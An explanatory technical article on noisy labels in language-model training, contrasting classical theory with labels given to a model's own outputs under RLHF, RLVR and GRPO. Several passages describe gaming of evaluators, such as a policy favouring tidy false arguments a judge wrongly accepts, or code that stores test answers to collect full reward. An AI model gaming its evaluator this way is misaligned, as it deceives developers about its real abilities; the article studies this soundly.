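# Labelling a model's own outputs: where the theory of noisy labels stops applying

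## What changes when a model's own outputs are labelled?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "truck". People and programs make mistakes when they label, and researchers have long studied how much these "noisy labels" harm the trained model and how to correct for them. They usually assume that somebody gathered and labelled the inputs before training began. Developers of language models now often have an evaluator label answers that the model writes during training. The labels change the model, which then writes different answers, so the errors in the labels come to depend partly on what the model has learned to write.

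In the older situation, the training examples and their labels are fixed. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on an online marketplace to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image. Their majority label was wrong for 9.03% of the images, or about 4,500, and a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. A classifier trained on the majority labels sees the same mistakes on the same images in every pass. If it starts to confuse trucks with cars, the images it trains on don't change.

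Suppose a language model is being trained on mathematics and is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes eight solutions, an evaluator marks each one, and a training step makes the accepted solutions more probable. The next time the question comes up, the changed model writes eight new solutions. The evaluator may have marked 10% of the original model's solutions wrongly, but its error rate on the changed model's solutions could be different. If the evaluator accepts some kinds of wrong solution more readily than others, training favours those kinds.

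### Policies, evaluators and rewards

Researchers call the model in training the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt, the text the model receives. An evaluator is whatever labels the outputs. It can be a person, a program such as a test suite, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model (explained below). The gold label is the correct verdict. It comes from a source that developers trust more than the evaluator but usually cannot consult on every output, such as a mathematician who checks each line of a solution.

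Many tasks have no answer key. To score an explanation of opportunity cost, one of Lambert's examples, somebody has to judge its clarity and completeness. Developers therefore often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The chosen answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out, only better than the alternative. A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

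P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. If one answer leads by one point, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score answers that no person has seen.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The last step normally includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a saved starting version, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty helps keep the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, which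 bears directly on labelling errors.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function, which typically returns 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails. For mathematics, the function compares the final answer with an answer key, and for code, it runs tests. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a program that only stored those three results would also receive the full reward.

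*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training rule for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, and then shifts probability towards the answers above the mean. If the evaluator accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer counts as +1.73 and each rejected one as −0.58. If all eight receive the same score, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

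### Two error rates and one index

Suppose a language model marks 1,000 answers to mathematics questions, and a mathematician then supplies the gold labels. The counts are invented.

| Gold label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 40 out of 400, or 10%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 60 out of 600, also 10%. The discrimination index J equals 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 0.8 here. Rad and colleagues credit this index to Youden (1950). A perfect evaluator has J = 1, and one that performs at chance has J = 0. A negative J means the evaluator accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

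J differs from plain accuracy. A judge that accepts everything has an FPR of 100% and an FNR of zero, so J = 0. It would still agree with the gold label 95% of the time on a batch in which 95% of the answers were correct. (For pairwise comparisons the mistake is to prefer the worse answer, so the accept-or-reject rates do not carry over directly.)

Two judges with the same J of 0.8 can make different kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, as when a judge accepts any wrong answer with a probability of 10%. It is output-dependent if its probability also depends on other features of the output, as when a judge accepts most wrong answers that have a certain layout and hardly any others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, calls output-dependent errors "systematic", and calls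 a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. Research on photographs similarly distinguishes class-dependent noise, which depends only on the true class of the image, from instance-dependent noise, which also depends on the image itself.

### Three changes

In a fixed noisy dataset, the inputs and labels are set before training, and some of the labels are wrong. In learner-generated data, the items that receive labels are outputs sampled from the policy, the model being trained. Such data are "on-policy" if they come from the policy's current version. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the word more loosely, for outputs from the same family of models, but this section uses the strict sense. Learner-generated data differ from a fixed noisy dataset in three ways.

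When a model's own outputs are labelled, the inputs come from the learner. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with classification, where every wrong label contributes to training. Suppose the answer key for the prime-number question says 78 by mistake. If none of the policy's solutions ends in 78, the checker rejects them all. The attempt is wasted, but the policy doesn't learn the wrong answer, and Yang and colleagues call the error "inactive". If some solutions do end in 78, training makes them more probable, and the error is "active". The same error can be harmless for one model and harmful for another, or become harmful later in the same model's training.

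The evaluator's average error rate is taken over the policy's outputs, so it changes when they do. Suppose that 360 of the 400 wrong answers in the table contain obvious slips, and the judge accepts 5% of these, or 18. The other 40 set out a false argument in tidy numbered steps, and the judge accepts 55% of these, or 22, which brings the total to the table's 40 false positives. After some training, the policy writes 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones per 1,000, and half of the wrong ones are now of the tidy kind. The same judge accepts 5 of the 100 obvious errors and 55 of the 100 tidy ones, so its FPR rises from 10% to 30%. If the FNR stays at 10%, J falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The judge has become less reliable on the policy's outputs, even though the policy improved and the judge itself did not change. The FPR could equally fall if training removed the tidy false arguments.

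Let a(y) be the probability that the evaluator accepts output y. The false positive rate (FPR) is the average of a(y) over wrong outputs, weighted by how often the policy produces each one. When the policy changes, these weights change, which can change the FPR if the evaluator's errors depend on the output. If the errors are purely random, a(y) is the same for every wrong output and the weights have no effect. Rad and colleagues therefore let both error rates vary over time, since the policy and the evaluator may change together. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost all the error rates they collected for automatic checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, so it is unclear what the rates would be during training.

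Outputs that the policy never samples never receive a label. In the photo collection, every image has a label, whatever the classifier predicts. A policy that writes eight solutions per visit will produce a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about once in 1,250 visits. Until then, the evaluator's verdict on that solution has no effect. An unusual correct method can therefore go unrewarded, and a flaw in the evaluator can go unnoticed. The missing labels are not random, because an output's chance of being labelled depends on the probability the policy gives it. Some training methods also discard labels. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, skip a mathematics prompt when the checker accepts all or none of the sampled answers, because they then cannot pair a correct answer with a wrong one.

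### From fixed data to learner-generated data

How far these changes apply depends on the training setup. A fixed labelled set, such as the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, is one extreme. The inputs, labels and labelling errors stay the same during training, and only the classifier changes. The classical theorems on noisy labels address this case.

A fixed preference dataset is already a little different, because a language model wrote the items in it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from pairs of answers that people have compared, ideally sampled from the reference model, and fits the policy to those comparisons without sampling anything new. Instead of using a separate reward model, DPO scores each answer by a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's. It then puts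 these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The prompts, answers and errors in the dataset stay fixed during training, but the answers the policy would write change, and no label covers the new ones. The stored answers may differ greatly from the policy's own even at the start, because in most of the popular datasets for such methods, according to Lambert, a strong model ranks the outputs of other models.

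Some developers collect labels in rounds. Meta's developers gathered human comparisons for the *Llama 2* models (2023) in weekly batches and trained successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They wanted comparisons of the latest version's outputs before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on outputs unlike those it has seen. Anthropic described a similar cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers trained the best policy they could, had paid workers compare that policy's outputs, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained fresh reward models and policies on the result. The outputs, labels and reward model all change between rounds, although the labelled data stay fixed within each one.

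When the reward model is frozen, the policy keeps producing new outputs during training, but no new human labels are collected. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compare offline and online methods that minimise the same loss. The offline method draws answers from a fixed dataset, while the online method samples them from the current policy and ranks them with a model trained on that same dataset. The human judgements and the scoring model are fixed, so a(y) is fixed too, but the average error rate can change as the outputs change. Random errors in the human labels can also become output-dependent errors in the reward model, because a model trained on a labeller's mistake repeats its own mistake whenever the same output comes up.

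A model's outputs can be more or less new. Lanchantin and colleagues generate answers with a copy of the model, which receives the latest weights every s training updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s is infinite, and they also test values of 5, 10 and 100. They use the same reward model on open-ended tasks whatever the value of s, so the outputs can be new while the evaluator is out of date.

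In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an evaluator marks every new output directly. When the evaluator is a program, its tests and answer key stay fixed while the model's outputs change. A frozen reward model also applies a fixed rule to changing outputs, but its blind spots come from the sample of earlier outputs it was trained on, while the program's come from whoever wrote the tests or answer key. Other evaluators can change during training. A person who marks every output may grow tired or adopt new standards, and developers may retrain a judge model alongside the policy. In those cases, the evaluator's reliability on a given output, a(y), changes as well as how often the model produces that output, so a shift in the measured error rate can't be attributed to one or the other.

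## What does the classical theory of noisy labels prove, and what does it assume?

The classical theorems concern classifiers, such as a program that tells trucks from cars. The nearest equivalent in language model training is a reward model, whose inputs are answers. The theorems prove that a classifier can learn the right rule even when 40% of its labels are wrong, provided that it has enough labels and that the errors meet certain conditions on how much their probability can vary from one input to another.

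### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proposed the simplest model. Their running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers on sight, using the results of thorough searches. Occasionally a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. In the model, each traveller comes from a distribution D, and noise reverses each label independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2.

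Suppose a rule for spotting smugglers is wrong about a share r of travellers. It disagrees with the noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability r(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − r)η. Adding the two gives

observed disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)r

With η = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, a rule that errs on 10% of travellers disagrees with 26%, and one that errs on 30% disagrees with 38%. More accurate rules still disagree with fewer labels, so given enough examples, the official can choose the rule that disagrees least.

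The noise does shrink the gaps between rules, by the factor 1 − 2η, so the official needs more examples to tell them apart. Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them perfect, and the official knows that the noise rate is at most η_b. In the form given by Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, the theorem says that

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

examples are enough to find a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and δ = 5%, that comes to about 5,900 examples if η_b is 0.2 and 53,000 if it is 0.4. With perfect labels, about 100 would do. Part of this difference comes from the method of proof: Angluin and Laird already mention a tighter bound, which Laird had worked out in 1987 and which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a similar result for linear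 classifiers, where 1/ε is the right order for random noise but arbitrary noise requires 1/ε².

The official doesn't need to know η in advance. A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate η, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of η.

The same number of examples is still enough if, whenever the coin comes up heads, an adversary who has seen all the earlier examples decides whether to reverse the label. Diochnos presents a proof of this, due to Sloan. Each time the adversary leaves a label correct, the perfect rule agrees with one more example, and no bad rule can gain more than one.

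Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary can replace the input as well as the label, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε for every distribution of inputs once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, that is a noise rate of 9.1%. If labels are flipped at random, or the adversary controls only the labels, the learner can tolerate any noise rate below 50%.

### Different error rates for each class

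Evaluators often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, use separate flip rates for positive examples (ρ₊) and negative ones (ρ₋). If "positive" means a correct answer, ρ₊ is the false-negative rate and ρ₋ is the false-positive rate. They assume that ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, which is equivalent to a discrimination index J above zero and allows one of the rates to exceed 1/2.

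When the flip rates differ, fitting the noisy labels directly can give the wrong rule. For example, if the flip rates are ρ₊ = 0.2 for positives and ρ₋ = 0.1 for negatives, and 55% of some type of answer is correct, then the share labelled correct is 0.8 × 55% + 0.1 × 45% = 48.5%. A classifier that follows the majority of labels will reject this type of answer, although most are correct. In general, such a classifier predicts "positive" only where the true probability of a positive is above (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is about 57% here.

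Natarajan and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss, the penalty ℓ(t, y) for predicting t when the label is y. Writing ρ(y) for the flip rate of class y, and −y for the opposite class, they replace ℓ with

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ(−y)) ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose the ordinary loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, and the classifier correctly predicts "positive" for a positive example. If the label is right, the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0 − 0.2 × 1)/0.7, or −0.286. If the label has flipped, it is (0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 0)/0.7, or 1.143.

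| Prediction for a positive example | Loss if the label is right (probability 0.8) | Loss if the label has flipped (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.286 | 1.143 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1 |

The averages equal the losses that correct labels would have given, but the individual values are more spread out than 0 and 1, and the spread grows as J falls. When both flip rates are 0.45, J is 0.1 and a correct prediction receives a loss of −4.5 or 5.5, so it takes many examples for the losses to average out.

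The sample bound reflects this cost. Let R(f) be the average loss of a classifier f on correctly labelled data, and let f̂ be the member of a set F of classifiers with the lowest corrected loss on n noisy examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ min R(f) + 4 L_ρ 𝓡(F) + 2 √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where the minimum is over F. The Rademacher complexity 𝓡(F) measures how well members of F can fit purely random labels on n examples. L_ρ is the steepness of the corrected loss, and is at most 2/J times the steepness L of the original. This limit is about 2.9L for the flip rates in the table and 20L when J is 0.1.

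The bound assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one distribution. The correction doesn't need this assumption, because the averages in the table hold for any single example whose flip rates are known. Independence brings the average over n examples close to its expected value for all the classifiers in F at once. Because the draws share one distribution, that expected value is also the classifier's loss on new data from the same source. If a classifier trained on the first 1,000 examples influenced which inputs came next, the proof would no longer apply.

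Learning may still succeed in that case. Natarajan and colleagues also mention online learning, in which a learner updates after every example and an adversary may choose the sequence. They can derive similar bounds there, as long as the labels flip independently.

They also offer a simpler correction, which keeps the ordinary loss but gives the two kinds of mistake different weights. For flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, a mistake on an example labelled positive gets a weight of 0.55, and one on an example labelled negative gets 0.45. The weighted error on noisy labels then equals 0.35 times the true error rate plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. Developers who don't know the flip rates can tune the weight by cross-validation. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the two methods achieved over 88% accuracy. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive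 Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended both to other measures of success, such as the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives. (A later section covers corrections for preferences and rewards.)

### Losses that need no correction

Some losses tolerate randomly flipped labels without adjustment. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved this for any number of classes k in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In their basic model, a label is right with probability 1 − η and otherwise equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong classes. They call a loss L symmetric if its values for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the classifier f predicts for an input x.

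The proof is short. For an input x with true class y, the expected loss over the random label is

(1 − η) L(f(x), y) + (η/(k − 1)) × (the sum of L(f(x), i) over the wrong classes i)

By symmetry, the sum over the wrong classes equals C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(1 − ηk/(k − 1)) L(f(x), y) + ηC/(k − 1)

Averaging over the inputs then gives the theorem:

noisy risk of f = (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × clean risk of f + ηC/(k − 1)

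"Risk" here means the average loss. If η is below (k − 1)/k, the factor in front of the clean risk is positive, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. Even with 60% of the labels wrong, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 61.7% of the labels, and one with a true error of 20% disagrees with 66.7%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels because the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

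The last step of the proof, averaging over the inputs, requires the input distribution and η to be the same for every classifier. All classifiers share one factor and one added constant only if this holds. Suppose two classifiers are evaluated on different inputs, with two classes and a loss of 0 or 1, so that C = 1. Classifier A has a true error of 10% and its inputs have a noise rate of 30%, so it disagrees with 0.4 × 10% + 30%, or 34%, of its labels. Classifier B has a true error of 20% and its inputs have a noise rate of 10%, so it disagrees with 0.8 × 20% + 10%, or 26%. Choosing the classifier with the lower noisy risk would select B, even though its true error is higher.

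The 0–1 loss is symmetric but hard to minimise directly. Mean absolute error is also symmetric, and it works with ordinary neural-network training. If a network gives the labelled class a probability u, the mean absolute error is 2(1 − u), and its sum over all k possible labels is always 2(k − 1). Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is −ln u, and its sum depends on the network's prediction. With two classes, the sum is 1.39 if the network gives each class 50%, and 2.41 if it gives them 90% and 10%.

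### Noise that varies with the input

People mislabel some photographs more often than others, so a single flip rate is seldom realistic. In *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) let the rate η(x) depend on the input x, with two classes and every rate below 1/2. For a symmetric loss, the noisy risk is the average of (1 − 2η(x)) L(f(x), y) plus a constant, so inputs with noisier labels get less weight.

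If some available classifier has zero clean risk, training on the noisy labels still leads to a classifier with zero clean risk, because zero loss on every input is the lowest possible under any weighting. If the lowest achievable clean risk is ε > 0, the noise can change which classifier has the lowest risk. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry prove that the chosen classifier's clean risk is then at most ε/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest flip rate. If that rate is 40%, the bound is 5ε.

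In an invented example, training chooses between two classifiers. The first is wrong only on a group that makes up 10% of the inputs and has perfect labels. The second is wrong only on a different group, which makes up 30% of the inputs and has a flip rate of 40%. The first disagrees with 22% of the noisy labels and the second with 18%, so training selects the second. Its true error of 30% is within the bound of 50% but is three times that of the first.

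Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, avoid the need for a perfect classifier by allowing a set of classifiers rich enough to treat every input separately. Let p(x) be the true probability that input x is positive, and p̃(x) the probability that its noisy label is positive. If the flip rate at x is the same for both classes,

p̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2η(x)) (p(x) − 1/2)

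As long as η(x) is below 1/2, p̃(x) and p(x) lie on the same side of 1/2, so the best prediction for x does not change. Menon and colleagues also show that if a classifier's error on noisy labels exceeds the lowest possible by some amount, its error on correct labels exceeds the lowest possible by at most that amount divided by 1 − 2η_max. If the highest flip rate is 40%, an excess of one percentage point on noisy labels means an excess of at most five points on correct ones.

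Menon and colleagues tested noise of this kind on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits close to the boundary between the two. With 30% of the training labels corrupted, a standard linear method still classified 94.5% of cleanly labelled test digits correctly. Isotron, an existing algorithm that they show can also learn from such labels, reached 95.7%. With 44.6% corrupted, accuracy fell to 68.7% for the linear method and 80.9% for Isotron. No flip rate exceeded 1/2, so the labels still carried enough information in principle, but not enough for these methods with this amount of data.

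The guarantee covers only the choice of the more probable class. Suppose a developer wants to keep only answers that are at least 90% likely to be correct. The matching cut-off for the noisy probability is 74% with a flip rate of 20%, and 58% with a flip rate of 40%. If the rate varies between answers and the developer doesn't know it, no single cut-off works. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2022) found that noise can also affect a network's confidence. A small network trained with 20% of the labels flipped was 98.4% accurate on clean test data, compared with 99.2% without noise, but its predictions were clearly less certain. They also found that networks trained with symmetric losses can still overfit wrong labels. The theorems describe the classifier with the lowest risk, and a network trained for too long on a finite dataset may end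 up far from it.

### Labels that mislead in one region

The results for varying noise require labels to be right more often than wrong on every input, so a low average error rate is not enough. The judge in the previous section's example had error rates of only 10%, but most of its labels on tidy false arguments were wrong.

Angluin and Laird give a minimal example with two possible inputs, a and b, both positive. Input a makes up 10% of the data and has a flip rate of 60%, while b makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 48%. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls a negative and b positive disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreement chooses it. More data makes this outcome more certain. But the chosen rule is wrong only about a, so its error is 10%.

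The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose that labels are wrong more often than right only in some region of the inputs, and that this region holds a share ε of them. A classifier that follows the majority of labels everywhere is correct outside the region and wrong inside it, so its error is ε. Following the labels in that region therefore costs at most ε in accuracy. (The classifier must be flexible enough to treat the region separately, or the damage can spread, as it did in the example with two classifiers.)

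The limit holds even if someone places the errors deliberately. Diochnos describes an attacker who picks a region containing about 10% of the inputs and reverses just over half of the labels there. Slightly more than 5% of the dataset's labels are then wrong, and the best-fitting rule is wrong throughout the region. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, the best-fitting rule would have stayed the same. The attacker can therefore cause an error rate about twice the share of wrong labels, but no higher than the region's share of the inputs.

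That share is measured under the training distribution. In the judge's case, the tidy false arguments were 4% of the policy's outputs at first and 10% after some training. If a reward model had learned to accept all of them, its error from these arguments alone would rise from 4% to 10%, even though the reward model had not changed. A later section examines which bounds fail for this reason.

### Four shared assumptions

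The theorems allow different kinds of error, but all except the online learning bounds make the same assumptions about how the data are generated.

1. The inputs come from a fixed distribution, whatever the learner does. Angluin and Laird say that their model suits a reliable mechanism that selects examples and "a separate, noisy one classifying them". Menon and colleagues likewise let noise change the labels but not the distribution of inputs.
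2. The corruption rule is fixed. The flip rate may depend on the class or on the input, but an input with a flip rate of 10% at the start of training still has that rate at the end.
3. The labels are drawn independently of the learner. Once the input and its true class are given, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the current classifier or its predictions. Sloan's adversary may use earlier examples to decide whether to reverse a label, but only where a coin toss allows it.
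4. The test distribution is the same as the training distribution. Diochnos describes this as a typical assumption and usually a crucial one for rigorous results. Angluin and Laird pointed out in 1988 how it could fail: if examples pass through a faulty transmission line that alters the inputs themselves, a theorem about the received data would measure error on the altered inputs instead of the original ones.

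## Do purely random labelling errors become more harmful when the model generates the data?

Random errors don't become more harmful just because the model writes the outputs being labelled. The classical proofs assume a fixed distribution of inputs, and a model's outputs change during training. But if the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct, the false positive and false negative rates stay the same when the model changes what it writes. Random errors still slow learning, and they can lower the final accuracy if training stops early or includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

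### Why the ranking of policies survives

Let s be a policy's true success rate. The evaluator accepts a share 1 − FNR of its correct outputs and a share FPR of its wrong ones, so

acceptance rate = (1 − FNR)s + FPR(1 − s) = FPR + Js

With both error rates at 10%, J is 0.8. The evaluator then accepts 58% of the outputs from a policy that is right 60% of the time, and 74% from one that is right 80% of the time. Accuracy is the only property of the policy that enters the formula. As long as J is positive, the more accurate policy has the higher expected acceptance rate, even if the two policies have no outputs in common.

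In the previous section, a classifier with a true error of 20% beat one with 10% because its inputs had less label noise. Purely random errors rule this out, since every policy faces the same two rates. (If the rates differ between prompts, the argument still holds for each prompt separately, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. The overall ranking can change, though, when one policy is better on the prompts with reliable labels and the other is better elsewhere.)

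The gaps between policies do shrink, to J times their original size. When 40% of verdicts are flipped, J is 0.2, so policies with success rates of 60% and 70% have acceptance rates of 52% and 54%. Telling them apart takes about 28 times as many labels as it would with a perfect evaluator.

### How random errors change the speed of learning

The identity compares finished policies. Rad and colleagues study where training leads by deriving an equation for p, the share of a policy's outputs for one prompt that are wrong. They assume small training steps and groups large enough for averages to be exact.

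The acceptance rate is q = 1 − FNR − Jp. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's normalisation, the average adjusted scores are:

correct outputs: (1 − FNR − q)/σ(p) = Jp/σ(p)

wrong outputs: (FPR − q)/σ(p) = −J(1 − p)/σ(p)

The gap between them is J/σ(p). For the judge with 10% error rates and a policy that is wrong 40% of the time, the gap is 1.62, compared with 2.04 for a perfect judge.

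The next step is to work out how far this gap moves the policy. Rad and colleagues describe the policy's tendency to be wrong by a number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A training step changes z in proportion to the average of each output's adjusted score times the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z. That derivative is 1 − p for a wrong output and −p for a correct one, so the average is

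p(1 − p) × [−J(1 − p)/σ(p)] + (1 − p)(−p) × [Jp/σ(p)] = −p(1 − p) J/σ(p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, and t counting training steps, the result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong outputs become steadily rarer, and p approaches 0. If J is zero, there is no systematic movement, only random fluctuation from sampling a limited number of outputs. If J is below zero, wrong outputs take over, and p approaches 1. (The equation assumes that p starts strictly between 0 and 1.)

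Most prompts have many correct and many wrong answers. Rad and colleagues extend the analysis by grouping outputs into recurring lines of reasoning, and the sign of J still determines whether the wrong ones disappear. When J is positive, the correct line of reasoning that starts out most probable eventually replaces the other correct ones. This also happens with a perfect evaluator, so labelling errors don't cause the loss of variety.

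The paper describes the effect of errors when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that they change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. It estimates that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. The equation gives a factor of exactly two when half the outputs are wrong and both error rates are 25%. When only 1% are wrong, however, learning is almost nine times slower with the same evaluator than with a perfect one. With perfect labels, σ(p) shrinks as failures become rare, which magnifies the penalty on each remaining failure. False negatives keep σ(p) large, so the penalty is not magnified in this way. Late in training, p falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are any.

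If the error rates drift during training, as Rad and colleagues allow, the equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, using the current J. An evaluator that starts at J = 0.6 and falls below zero would first improve the policy and then make it worse. Their experiments keep the rates fixed, and they leave drifting rates to future work. (The next section covers errors that depend on the output.)

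### Why a penalty lowers the endpoint

"Rate, not fate" holds only if nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The usual penalty for leaving the reference model does. It equals βD, where D measures the distance and β sets the strength. With raw accept-or-reject rewards, training then maximises

FPR + Js − βD

Adding a constant or dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so this is equivalent to maximising

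s − (β/J)D

Random errors therefore act like a stronger penalty. With J = 0.5, the penalty has twice its intended effect.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time and β is 0.5. With a perfect evaluator (J = 1), the best policy is right 76% of the time, but with J = 0.5 it is right only 54% of the time. More training can't close this gap, because the policy that is right 54% of the time is already optimal under the objective. A developer who knew J could close it by halving β.

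GRPO also divides the rewards by σ(p), so the penalty acts like βσ(p)/J. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a single stable share of wrong outputs, strictly between 0 and 1. This share is below the reference model's if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. The penalty therefore prevents a complete collapse even when the evaluator is misleading. If the penalty is strong, the improvement over the reference model is roughly proportional to J/β. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise concludes that GRPO still improves the policy under random flips but converges to a worse endpoint.

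### Experiments with random flips

Several groups have flipped verdicts at random during training and compared the results with training on the original verdicts. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Each flip reversed the verdicts on all four answers to a problem. Without flips, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of the problems flipped, it reached 72.02%. With 50% flipped, which makes J zero, training failed.

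Lv and colleagues suggest that the model tolerates so many flips because even wrong answers contain useful reasoning. To test this, they rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model's reasoning became too long to finish. Much of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about correctness, so the 72.02% is weaker evidence of learning from noisy verdicts than it seems. A simpler explanation for the tolerance is that, with 40% flips, a correct answer still earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one only 40%.

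Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same study. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30% flips, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, which also limited its performance without noise.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied which verdicts flip together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 programs per problem, and scored each program by the share of three unit tests it passed. They drew new flips each time a problem came up. Without flips, the average score late in training was 0.890. When flips affected all 16 programs at once, it was 0.884 with 20% flips, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, so a moderate loss is possible.

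Flipping the results of individual programs lowered scores more than flipping those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual flips lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group flips lowered it to 0.891. GLM4 9B's best score fell from 0.905 to 0.866 with individual flips and to 0.900 with whole-group flips. Each figure for individual flips comes from only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

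Each program's expected reward is f + (1 − 2f)r, where r is its true score and f is the flip rate, whether results are flipped individually or a whole group at a time. The difference arises when GRPO compares programs within a group. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every adjusted score in it, so the average update is 1 − 2f times the correct one. At a 10% flip rate, this leaves 90% of groups untouched on average, whereas individual flips leave all 16 results correct in only about 19% of groups (0.9^16).

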